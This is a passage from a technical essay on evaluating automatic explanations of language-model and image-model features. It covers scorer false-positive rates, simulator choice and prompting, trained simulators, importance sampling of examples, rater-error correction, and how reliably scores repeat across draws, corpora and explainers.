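For "the word stop", $q$ is 0.9%, $S_n$ is 0 and $S_o$ is 1, which gives 99.1%. So a researcher can use near misses to find the fault and still estimate its effect on the whole corpus, if the tested near misses are a random sample of their kind. Converting this estimate to precision also requires the feature's activation rate.

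The share $q$ is easy to measure when the near misses come from a neighboring feature. A program can count the passages where the neighbor fires and the explained feature doesn't, without running a scorer. For passages found by similarity, the researcher can set a minimum similarity and count the inactive passages above it. Edited and model-written passages have no frequency in the corpus, so a test on them can show that an explanation is wrong but can't estimate how often it would be wrong there.

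## Choosing the model that does the predicting

Once the researcher has chosen the passages, a model has to apply the explanation to them, and the score depends on how well it does this. A low score may mean that the explanation is wrong, that the scorer can't apply a correct explanation, or that the feature has no short description. Bills and colleagues point out that a neuron could respond to a concept that people don't understand or have no word for. A high score can also mislead, because a capable scorer can sometimes guess what a vague explanation leaves out.

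### How many false alarms a scorer can afford

As noted earlier, the scorer's own mistakes do the most damage on random samples. Suppose an explanation is perfect, the feature is active on 0.1% of passages, and the scorer recognises 95% of those. The earlier formula for $\varphi$ gives these results for different false-positive rates:

| Scorer's false-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Correlation in an even mix | Precision over the corpus | Correlation over the corpus |
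|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 9% | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 49% | 0.68 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.93 |

If a scorer has a false-positive rate of 1% and misses 5% of active passages, finding those passages would raise the correlation only from 0.29 to 0.30. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 0.68 with the same explanation.

Hits and false alarms are equal in number when $f = \pi r/(1-\pi)$, where $f$ is the scorer's false-positive rate, $\pi$ is the feature's activation rate, and $r$ is the scorer's coverage. For a rare feature, the false-positive rate therefore has to be about as low as the activation rate for half of the scorer's positive predictions to be right. The requirement is stricter for single tokens. If a feature fires on one token in 2,600, a scorer with 95% coverage meets it only by making no more than one false alarm per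 2,700 or so inactive tokens.

An ordinary detection test is too small to show whether a scorer's false-positive rate is that low. On 100 random inactive passages, a scorer with a rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of producing no false positives, but even a scorer with a rate of 1% has a 37% chance. Anyone who plans to report scores on random text should first test the scorer on about 10,000 inactive passages, using features simple enough for a program to label the passages correctly. The low random-only scores for GPT-2 XL's neurons may be partly due to GPT-4's false positives, but it is hard to say how much without such a test.

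### Larger and newer scorers

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tested simulators of different sizes and had contractors score explanations. According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary, simulation improved with model size but had not reached human performance. They add that OpenAI was concerned about explanations that help a model predict activations in ways people can't follow. OpenAI therefore checked whether people preferred the explanations with higher scores, and they did.

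Paulo and colleagues later gave the same explanations to three scorers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and versions of Llama with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. These are the median scores, with the range of the middle half in brackets:

| Test | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.26 (0.25–0.31) | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) | 0.33 (0.29–0.36) |
| Detection | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.72 (0.58–0.87) |
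| Fuzzing | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.76 (0.66–0.88) |

Llama 70B did better than Llama 8B on every test. Claude improved on Llama 70B only in simulation, which Paulo and colleagues attribute to simulation being the more complex task. With Llama 70B as the scorer, scores on the yes-or-no tests were probably limited more by the explanations than by the scorer.

The difference between the two Llama models is large compared with the differences researchers use these scores to measure. In the same study, replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B as the scorer raised the fuzzing score by 0.06, while an SAE with 131,000 features scored only 0.03 higher than one with 16,000. If two papers used different scorers, a small gap between their fuzzing scores is not evidence that one SAE is easier to explain than the other.

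A smaller scorer may still be good enough for comparisons within one study. EleutherAI found that scores from models of different sizes correlate, and suggested that more data could make it possible to estimate a curve for converting between them. Fuzzing and detection are also cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is between fuzzing or detection with Llama 70B and simulation with Claude, because simulation benefits from the stronger model. By the estimates given earlier, simulating features with Claude one token at a time costs over 300 times as much as fuzzing them with Llama.

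### Jev and GPT-4 on the same neurons

Chen compared GPT-4's published simulations with new ones from Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Both used GPT-4's explanations and OpenAI's top-and-random passages for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. For each token, Jev chose among ten levels, from no connection with the description to the strongest possible instance of it, and Chen used the average level, weighted by probability, as the predicted activation. Chen also ran several open models on the same neurons:

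| Simulator | How it made its predictions | Mean simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | One question per token, ten levels | 0.197 |
| Jev | One question per token, four levels | 0.191 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI's 2023 simulations | 0.160 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All tokens at once | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-8B | Jev's ten-level questions | 0.072 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jev's ten-level questions | 0.068 |
| Laya, 322 million parameters | Jev's ten-level questions | 0.012 |
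| Laya, 421 million parameters | Jev's ten-level questions | 0.000 |

Jev scored higher than GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons. Its average score fell to 0.017 when Chen gave it explanations from other neurons, so it was using the explanations. But about 0.027 of its 0.037 lead came from telling passages apart, and only 0.010 came from picking out tokens within them.

Jev's lead also disappeared when Chen used rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations instead of their sizes. Jev averaged 0.074 and GPT-4 0.083, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the four-level scale, GPT-4 was significantly ahead. Jev is therefore better at giving high values to the passages where the neuron is strongly active, but there is little sign that it orders tokens better overall.

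Jev may have scored higher than GPT-4 because it could read the whole passage, while GPT-4 saw only the text up to each token. This seems to matter little, since Jev's average fell only from 0.185 to 0.182 when Chen hid the later text on 100 neurons. Jev may also have been trained on OpenAI's public release of the explanations and activations, which is harder to rule out because Jev's developer has not disclosed its training data.

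The two Laya models are also built to choose from fixed answers, and they did no better with the right explanations than with shuffled ones. So Jev's result doesn't show that this type of model is generally good at simulation. The difference between Llama-3.1-8B's score and GPT-4's was not statistically significant, although Llama's rank correlation was lower. This near match by a much smaller model from 2024 suggests that poor explanations, or neurons without a simple meaning, account for much of the low average.

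Chen did not run a current closed language model as a simulator. The comparison therefore does not show how much higher than 0.160 the strongest models of 2026 would score with the same explanations, and it is not a modern repeat of OpenAI's experiment on simulator size.

### All at once or one token at a time

The two Llama results in the table come from the same weights, so the way a researcher asks for predictions matters as well as the model. In the all-at-once method, the prompt lists the passage's tokens with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. At each "unknown", the researcher reads the model's probability for each whole number from 0 to 10 and takes the probability-weighted average as the prediction.

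The average keeps information that the most likely answer can lose. Suppose a simulator gives a token a 70% chance of having an activation of 0 and a 30% chance of 10. Its most likely answer is 0, but its average is 3. If that token is the only active one and the simulator predicts 0 everywhere else, the averages correlate perfectly with the real activations, while the most likely answers are all 0 and have no correlation with them.

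The alternative is to ask about each token separately, which repeats the explanation and the text many times. On the passages that both Llama runs completed, Jev's separate questions scored 0.057 lower than the all-at-once method and did worse on 282 of the 400 neurons. The wording and rating scale also differed, so separating the questions may not be the only cause. But the drop is larger than Jev's lead over GPT-4, so reports of simulation scores should state which method was used.

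As the four-token examples showed, correlation ignores the overall scale of the predictions. Adding a constant to all of them makes no difference either. For any positive $\alpha$ and any $\beta$,

$$r(a,\ \alpha \hat a + \beta) = r(a, \hat a)$$

where $a$ is the list of true activations and $\hat a$ the list of simulated ones. For this reason, OpenAI's calibration step, which fits a straight line from simulated to true activations, can't change the correlation as long as the line slopes upwards.

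A nonlinear adjustment to the predictions can change their correlation with the true activations, even if it keeps the predictions in the same order. If the true activations are 0, 1 and 2, predictions of 0, 1 and 4 have a correlation of 0.96 instead of 1. Changing the number of levels in the question can also do more than rescale the predictions, because the scorer may answer differently. Jev's average was 0.019 lower with two levels than with ten.

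Yes-or-no tests are more sensitive to how readily the scorer answers yes. On fuzzing items for 50 GPT-2 features, Jev had an AUC of 0.949 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.797 with a probability cut-off of 0.5. On detection, it had an AUC of 0.893 and a balanced accuracy of 0.803. AUC is normally higher than balanced accuracy, but the much wider gap on fuzzing suggests that Jev ranked the items well and the cut-off was poorly placed. Reporting AUC avoids this problem if the scorer provides probabilities.

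### What scorers find easy and hard

A scorer can judge whether a passage is about law or cooking, but it may have more trouble with spelling, because language models receive tokens instead of letters. When GPT-3.5 prepared test sentences for Huang and colleagues, most of its mistakes involved spelling and similar properties. An explanation of a feature for words ending in a certain letter could therefore score lower than an equally accurate explanation of a feature for a topic.

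The wording of an explanation can help the simulator. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives several candidate explanations for a neuron that responds to pieces of words. One that listed fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, while "tokens with specific capitalized letters, especially 'A', 'B'" scored 0.28. The list is more accurate, and the simulator can match tokens against it without having to reason about letters.

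Some features depend on information that the scorer doesn't have. EleutherAI found GPT-2 features that respond to a token's position in the text. An excerpt doesn't show whether its first token was the 10th or the 200th in the original, so the scorer couldn't use even a correct explanation unless the test supplied the positions. Such features made up less than 0.1% of any layer, so they have little effect on an average score, but a low score for one of them wouldn't show that its explanation was wrong.

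A feature's effect on the model's output can also be easier to describe than the text that activates it. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on unrelated function words and punctuation but makes words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. To use the explanation "this feature promotes gendered pronouns", the scorer would have to predict what the subject model is about to write. Paulo and colleagues suggest testing such explanations by strengthening the feature while the subject model writes and then measuring how much easier the explanation is to guess from the resulting text. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test than those with high ones.

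When an explanation is vague, the simulator has to choose among several readings. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "plus", with a long explanation about "logical operators and conjunctions" that mentions addition, contrast and comparison. In a sentence containing "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation and construction costs", the simulator correctly predicted activity on "plus" alone, although "and" also fits the description. The explanation scored 0.73, probably partly because the simulator guessed correctly.

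The simulator can just as easily guess wrong. Another explanation covered verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate movement. The simulator predicted activity on "waited" and on the wrong "to", and missed the real activation in "to close down", so the explanation scored 0.04. The same explanation got 0.74 on the embedding score, because most of the activating passages mention motion. Using several scorers on a sample of explanations would show which explanations depend on a scorer guessing correctly, since a precise explanation should lead different scorers to similar predictions.

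### A simulator trained for the task

Choi and colleagues at Transluce trained a simulator instead of relying on prompts. They wanted to rank many candidate explanations for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and even the all-at-once method was too slow with a model large enough to do the task well. They trained another copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to read an explanation and a passage and output an activation from 0 to 10 for every token. The trained simulator needs no example questions or placeholders, so its prompt is much shorter.

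The training had two stages because accurate explanations are expensive to write by hand:

1. Choi and colleagues took about 2,100 neurons, paired their passages with randomly chosen candidate explanations, and trained the first simulator to predict the real activations.
2. They used that simulator to find the best candidate for each of 2,000 newly sampled neurons, and trained a second simulator on the winners.

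They then compared automatic explanations with a human expert's for 100 neurons, using both the trained simulator and a prompted Llama 70B:

| Simulator | Automatic explanations | Human explanations | Neurons where the automatic one scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The automatic explanations scored higher with both simulators. But changing the simulator raised the average by more than 0.2, about four times the difference between the two kinds of explanation. The gap between 0.61 and an older score from a prompted simulator therefore doesn't measure how much the explanations improved.

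Part of the gain surely comes from better simulation, since a trained model has learned the format, the scale and how often neurons fire. But Choi and colleagues warn that training may also teach the simulator connections between explanations and activations that people can't interpret, which would give high scores to explanations that are less useful to a reader. The first stage makes this a real concern because many of the randomly chosen explanations must have been poor, and training still rewarded the simulator for predicting the right activations from them.

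The trained simulator learned from explanations by an automatic explainer similar to the one in the comparison, so it may also have favoured that style and scored the human expert's explanations lower because of their wording. Choi and colleagues ran the prompted Llama 70B for this reason. The gap was smaller with Llama, and that result is better evidence that the automatic explanations were slightly better, though the human expert had been allowed to revise explanations using the trained simulator's scores.

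Training can fix some of a simulator's blind spots. The simulator at first couldn't handle explanations that mentioned the special tokens that structure a chat, because it used the same tokens itself. Choi and colleagues added four new tokens to its vocabulary to represent these special tokens, and in the first stage of training they included all the neurons they had found with such explanations.

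### Agreement with people and between metrics

If a score depends on the scorer, researchers can check it against human judgements. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 passages, with at least five passages for each feature. The scale ran from 1, for an explanation unrelated to the text, to 4, for one that describes the activation of the tokens.

Paulo and colleagues used 800 explanations to calculate each metric's rank correlation with these ratings and with the other metrics. The table below gives the results. The surprisal metric measures how much an explanation $z$ helps a language model predict a passage $x$. It ranks passages by $\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$, where $\tilde z$ is the uninformative description "Various unrelated sentences", and the score is the AUC of that ranking.

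| Metric | Human ratings | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.44 | – | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Detection | 0.59 | – | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.79 | – |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.28 | – | 0.79 |

Fuzzing agrees best with people, but with only 81 explanations, the true correlation behind the measured 0.60 could easily be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.7. The first three metrics' lead over the last two is more convincing than the order among the three. The ratings also measure how well an explanation fits a given text, so someone who never sees the passages where "the word stop" fails could rate it highly on "don't stop". Agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a metric penalises explanations for being too broad.

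The correlations between metrics mostly reflect what each one tests. Embedding and surprisal, like detection, test whether the explanation identifies the right passages, not the right tokens. A correlation of 0.44 between detection and simulation therefore doesn't mean that either is unreliable. Fuzzing, detection and simulation also all used Llama 70B as the scorer, so some of their agreement may come from shared mistakes.

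Scorer mistakes can also reduce agreement between metrics. When Claude replaced Llama as the simulator for 100 features, the correlation of simulation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and with detection from 0.31 to 0.38. Paulo and colleagues kept Llama as the scorer for the other metrics, so the increase can't come from the same model repeating its own errors. Llama's weaker simulations probably caused some of the earlier disagreement.

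### Scoring features without explanations

A researcher who only wants to know whether an SAE's features are interpretable can avoid part of this problem by not writing explanations. Chen says that Paulo and Belrose do this in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* (2026) so that the explainer's ability doesn't affect the result. A feature with a clear pattern would then not get a low score just because a model described it badly.

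An experiment with images shows how much a written description can lose. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, showed GPT-5.6-Terra two similar images and asked which one activated an SAE feature more strongly. For features of the image model DINOv3, they gave it either a written description of the feature or examples of images:

| What GPT-5.6-Terra received | Accuracy on bird photographs | Accuracy on ImageNet |
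|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strongly and weakly activating images | 73.0% | 76.9% |

Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.6-Terra did better with the strongly activating images than with the descriptions it had written from them, especially on birds, where the features involve finer distinctions. The weakly activating images helped even more, since they show what the feature does not respond to. The comparison slightly favours images, because the model can match a test image to an example by general appearance without working out what the feature represents.

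Scoring a feature without an explanation still depends on the scorer's ability. A model that can't recognise a spelling pattern from a description may not recognise it from examples either, and a feature with a consistent meaning would then still look uninterpretable. The result also applies to the feature, not to any particular description of it, so a researcher who wants to publish descriptions or use them to search a model's features still has to test them.

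## How many examples to use, and whether the score repeats

A score comes from a sample of passages, so scoring the same explanation on another sample gives a different number. For detection, the typical size of this error is easy to calculate. If an explanation has coverage $r$ and specificity $s$, and the test uses $n_+$ activating and $n_-$ inactive passages, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is

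$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n_+}+\frac{s(1-s)}{n_-}}$$

With a coverage of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the true balanced accuracy is 0.85 and the errors are:

| Activating passages | Inactive passages | Error for one feature | Error for the average of 250 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.079 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.044 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

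The second row matches EleutherAI's detection test. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many passages. With ten passages of each kind, classifying one differently changes the score by 0.05, so a gap of that size between two features is almost no evidence of a real difference.

The average over 250 features is accurate even with ten passages of each kind, because the errors in individual scores largely cancel. A paper can therefore report a stable average even if its scores for individual features are mostly noise. The errors don't cancel if something shifts every feature's score in the same direction, which seems to have happened in one of the experiments below.

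### Weighting a mixed sample back to the corpus

More passages make the score for an even mix more precise, but that score still describes a population in which the feature fires half the time. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, can turn it into an estimate for the whole corpus. The researcher draws informative passages more often than they occur, and then gives each one a weight of $p/q$. Here $p(x)$ is the chance of drawing passage $x$ uniformly from the corpus, and $q(x)$ is the chance of drawing it under the researcher's own scheme. For any quantity $h(x)$, the weighted average over the sample estimates the average over the corpus:

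$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of passages, but activating passages make up half of the sample. Each activating passage gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each inactive one gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998, so one false alarm counts as much as 999 hits.

The weights correct the proportions, but they can't supply an error that the sample doesn't contain. In the invented corpus, the explanation "the word stop" wrongly fits 0.9% of inactive passages. With 50 activating and 50 random inactive passages, the reweighted correlation would be:

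| Inactive passages with "stop" in the sample | Chance | Reweighted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 1.00 |
| One | 29% | 0.22 |
| Two or more | 7% | 0.15 or less |

The true value is 0.31, but no sample of this kind can produce it. Most samples give the explanation a perfect score, and the rest give it a score that is too low.

The sample therefore has to favour passages that fit the explanation as well as passages that activate the feature. A researcher could divide 100 passages like this:

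| Passages | Share of the corpus | Number in the sample | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 0.1% | 40 | 0.0025 |
| Contain "stop", feature inactive | 0.9% | 40 | 0.0225 |
| All others | 99.0% | 20 | 4.95 |

The explanation "the word stop" fits the first 80 passages. Its hits have a total weight of 0.1 and its false alarms 0.9, so its precision is 10% and its correlation is 0.31, both of which exactly match the true values. The score for "stop after don't" still depends on how many of the 40 activating passages contain "don't", but it usually falls between 0.72 and 0.82, close to the true score of 0.77.

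The last 20 passages are weighted so heavily that a single scoring mistake can badly distort the estimate. If the scorer wrongly answers yes on one of them, the estimated precision of "the word stop" falls from 10% to 1.7%. Any heavily weighted passage that the scorer accepts is therefore worth rereading by hand.

### Using a cheap model to choose the examples

A keyword search can find passages containing "stop", but most explanations are harder to search for. Oikarinen and colleagues faced this problem in their 2025 preprint on human ratings of image neurons. They wanted to measure the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of a concept across 50,000 images, without paying people to label them all.

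The correlation between a neuron's activations and a concept's labels is the average of $\bar a_i \bar c_i$, where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ is the concept label, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Sampling each image with probability proportional to $|\bar a_i \bar c_i|$ minimises the variance of the estimate, because every image drawn then makes a weighted contribution of the same size.

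The activations are cheap to compute, but the labels are what the study is trying to collect. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess them. In the published version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations*, the chance of drawing image $i$ is

$$q(x_i) = 0.8\,\frac{|\bar a_i\,\hat c_i|}{\sum_j |\bar a_j\,\hat c_j|} + 0.2\,\frac{1}{N}$$

where $\hat c_i$ is SigLIP's rescaled guess and $N$ is the number of images. The uniform part keeps an image in play even if SigLIP misses the concept in it, and it also prevents any weight from exceeding 5.

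This kind of sampling needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same accuracy in the preprint, and about 13 times fewer in the published version. The published version's test with real raters covered ten neurons and 600 images each, compared with five neurons and 300 images in the preprint. If no low-compute model is available, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest sampling by the square of the rescaled activation, which saved fewer labels but still clearly beat uniform sampling.

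Their formula is less suitable for a very sparse text feature. If the guesses about where "the word stop" fits were perfect, 98% of the non-uniform draws would go to activating passages, because the product is largest there. A sample of 100 would still have a 41% chance of containing no inactive "stop" passage, in which case the explanation would again look perfect. The formula assumes the mean and spread of the labels are known, but in practice the researcher has to estimate them from the same sample. Fixing the number of examples from each group, as in the 40/40/20 division, avoids this problem.

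### Correcting the raters' mistakes

The published version raised the estimate of the raters' error rate from 13% to 23%. To limit the damage, Oikarinen and colleagues collected several ratings per image and used Bayes' rule to turn them into a probability. Let $\eta$ be the raters' error rate and $\beta$ the chance, before any ratings, that the concept is present. If $k$ of $m$ raters say it is, the label becomes

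$$c = \frac{\beta\,(1-\eta)^{k}\,\eta^{\,m-k}}{\beta\,(1-\eta)^{k}\,\eta^{\,m-k} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^{k}\,(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

With the published values of $\eta = 0.23$ and $\beta = 0.05$, two yes votes out of three give a label of 0.15, and three out of three give 0.66. A majority vote would record a 1 in both cases. The correction is large because the concept is rare, so when two of three raters vote yes, they are more likely to have made the same mistake than to be right.

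The researcher can also replace $\beta$ with SigLIP's own probability for each image. In the preprint, this hybrid needed about a fifth as many ratings as the other methods, while the method with a fixed $\beta$ did about as well as majority voting. The published paper reports a reduction of about threefold. Together, the hybrid and the sampling method cut the cost of the whole study from about $90,000 to $2,160.

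The same correction could combine several answers from language-model scorers, but it assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. A model asked the same question three times will probably repeat its mistake, and the correction would then make the combined answer look far more certain than it is.

The preprint used these methods to compare five ways of explaining neurons, each limited to short, simple explanations. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it could use only one. CLIP-Dissect matches neurons to concepts with another image-text model, INVERT searches the dataset's class labels, and Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use large language models. These are the average correlations over 100 neurons in each of two image models:

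| Method | ResNet-50, fixed $\beta$ | ResNet-50, SigLIP's probability | ViT-B-16, fixed $\beta$ | ViT-B-16, SigLIP's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |

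Linear Explanations came first in every column, as it did in the published version. But SigLIP helped choose the images, supplied the starting probabilities in two of the columns, and provided the labels from which this version of Linear Explanations learned its concepts. A consistent SigLIP error could therefore raise Linear Explanations' score. The fixed-$\beta$ columns are fairer in this respect, and there its lead over the runner-up is only 0.02 to 0.03, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02 on each average. The order of the other methods is even less certain.

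### Scoring the same features again

Importance sampling can correct for a known sampling scheme, but it doesn't show whether a score would repeat. van der Ben and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 features in each experiment and used four metrics: simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity measure. They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

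- **Corpus:** the Pile (a large mixed collection of text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code.
- **Draw:** five random selections of ten passages from each feature's 100 most strongly activating ones.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Wording:** the original explanation and three paraphrases, scored on the same passages.

To measure how well the scores repeated, they used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

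$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across repeats. If every feature gets the same score each time and the features differ, the ICC is 1. If two scores for the same feature are no more alike than scores for two different features, it is 0, and an estimate from real data can fall slightly below that. By the usual convention, values under 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good. In each cell below, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

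| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

No metric gave consistent scores when the draw of examples or the corpus changed. Simulation and detection did give consistent scores when the wording changed, which suggests that random variation in the scorer's answers was not the main problem for these two metrics.

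A low ICC can also mean that the features' scores are too similar to tell apart. In the examples that van der Ben and colleagues print, nearly all detection and fuzzing scores are between 0.50 and 0.65, in steps of 0.05. With ten activating and ten inactive passages, scores of 0.50 and 0.65 differ by only three correct answers. A more varied set of features, or more passages, might have produced a higher ICC with the same metric.

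Each draw also produced a new explanation, so the low values for draws don't come from the scored passages alone. But the results for one feature suggest that the explanation was often not the cause. Three of its five draws produced the explanation "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", and the other two produced very similar ones. Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

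### What the simulation scores measured

Van der Ben and colleagues say their simulation predicts an activation for every token, but in the prompt they print, they ask for one number per passage. The difference matters because a correlation calculated from few numbers varies a lot by chance. The correlation between two unrelated lists of $n$ independent numbers has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.33 for 10 numbers and 0.23 for 20. For the 640 tokens in twenty of their passages, it would be about 0.04, or somewhat more because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

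Within each draw, the standard deviation of the reported simulation scores was between 0.21 and 0.35. A spread that large is much more consistent with correlating one number per passage than one number per token. If so, the simulation results mostly show that a correlation over a handful of passages is unreliable, and they are little evidence of whether OpenAI's token-level scores would repeat.

The averages are also puzzling:

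| Average score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Purity, Pythia | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Purity, Apertus | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Detection, Pythia | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

If the passages for each feature were an independent random sample, an average over more than 200 features should vary by about 0.02 from draw to draw, but the simulation averages for Pythia differ by up to 0.65. For both simulation and purity, the five draws also fall in the same order in two unrelated models. Something must have shifted the scores of nearly all the features together. One possibility is that each draw used the same random seed for every feature, and so picked the same ranks from each feature's list of 100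 passages.

This shift lowers the ICC for draws, because the version van der Ben and colleagues used counts the shift as variation within each feature. A rough calculation from the reported averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the shift would raise the simulation ICC to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. These values are still poor, so the shift is not the only reason the scores failed to repeat.

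Rare features may have added to the problem. On the Pile, only 143 of 258 Pythia features had ten activating passages. For the other 115, a "top 100" list must have contained fewer than 100 passages or included some on which the feature was inactive or nearly so.

### Which features come out on top

Someone choosing features to study needs the same ones to score highest each time the scoring is repeated. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of features that appear in both of two top-$k$ lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. They divided the index by $k/(2N-k)$, its approximate value for random lists from $N$ features. The result, called the lift, is about 1 if the overlap is no better than chance.

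For the top ten features on different draws, the lift (the overlap relative to chance) was 0.82 for simulation on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus. For detection, it was 2.09 on Pythia and 0.99 on Apertus. With about 240 features, two random top-ten lists share 0.4 features on average, so a lift of 2.09 is only about one shared feature. Fuzzing had the highest lift across draws, 6.19 on Pythia, but this is still only two or three shared features. When only the wording changed, the lift for detection was over 40, or about nine shared features.

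Averaging several draws can make individual scores more reliable. If one draw has an intraclass correlation of $\rho$, the average of $m$ independent draws has

$$\rho_m = \frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Detection on Pythia has an ICC of 0.18 and would need to be averaged over 14 draws to reach 0.75. Fuzzing, at 0.35, would need six. At ten activating passages per draw, 14 draws require 140 activating passages, and many sparse features have fewer than that in a corpus of 10,000 passages. If a metric's ICC is near zero, averaging doesn't help in practice, and the researcher has to find out what is wrong with the test.

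### Comparing SAE designs

Van der Ben and colleagues also scored three SAE designs and estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores. The cells give percentages for Pythia and then Apertus:

| Metric | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
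| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The paper's main text gives different figures for some of these, including 59% for the draw in Pythia simulation and 67% in Pythia purity. In both sets of figures, the design of the SAE contributes much less than the choices about scoring. But the five columns add up to about 100%, so they leave out the differences between features and are not shares of the total variation in scores. A new corpus also brings new passages and usually a new explanation, so the corpus column probably includes some of the same noise as the draw column. Some of the rest may reflect real differences between corpora, since a feature can behave differently in code and in encyclopedia articles.

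SAE designs may still be comparable despite these percentages, because noise in individual features mostly cancels in an average over 250 of them. On Pythia, a standard SAE averaged 0.76 on simulation and a Matryoshka SAE, which learns features at several levels of detail, averaged 0.60. That gap is about five times its standard error but much smaller than the 0.65 by which the average moved between draws, so scoring the two SAEs on different draws could easily hide or reverse it. The choice of metric also matters, because the Matryoshka SAE scored slightly higher on detection, at 0.68 compared with 0.66.

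These results come from one scorer, Gemini Flash, and one layer of each model. A different scorer could be more or less consistent, and van der Ben and colleagues don't claim that the results hold for other scorers, layers or SAE designs.

### Checking and reporting stability

van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check to run before reading anything into a difference between scores. The version below adds two precautions suggested by their own results, a fixed explanation and a comparison of the averages:

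1. Choose one thing to vary. The draw is the cheapest, and it was often the least stable. To test the scored passages alone, keep the explanation and the scorer fixed.
2. Score the same features on several independent draws, with a new random seed for each feature. Van der Ben and colleagues used five draws, which took about 25 model calls per feature, including the new explanations.
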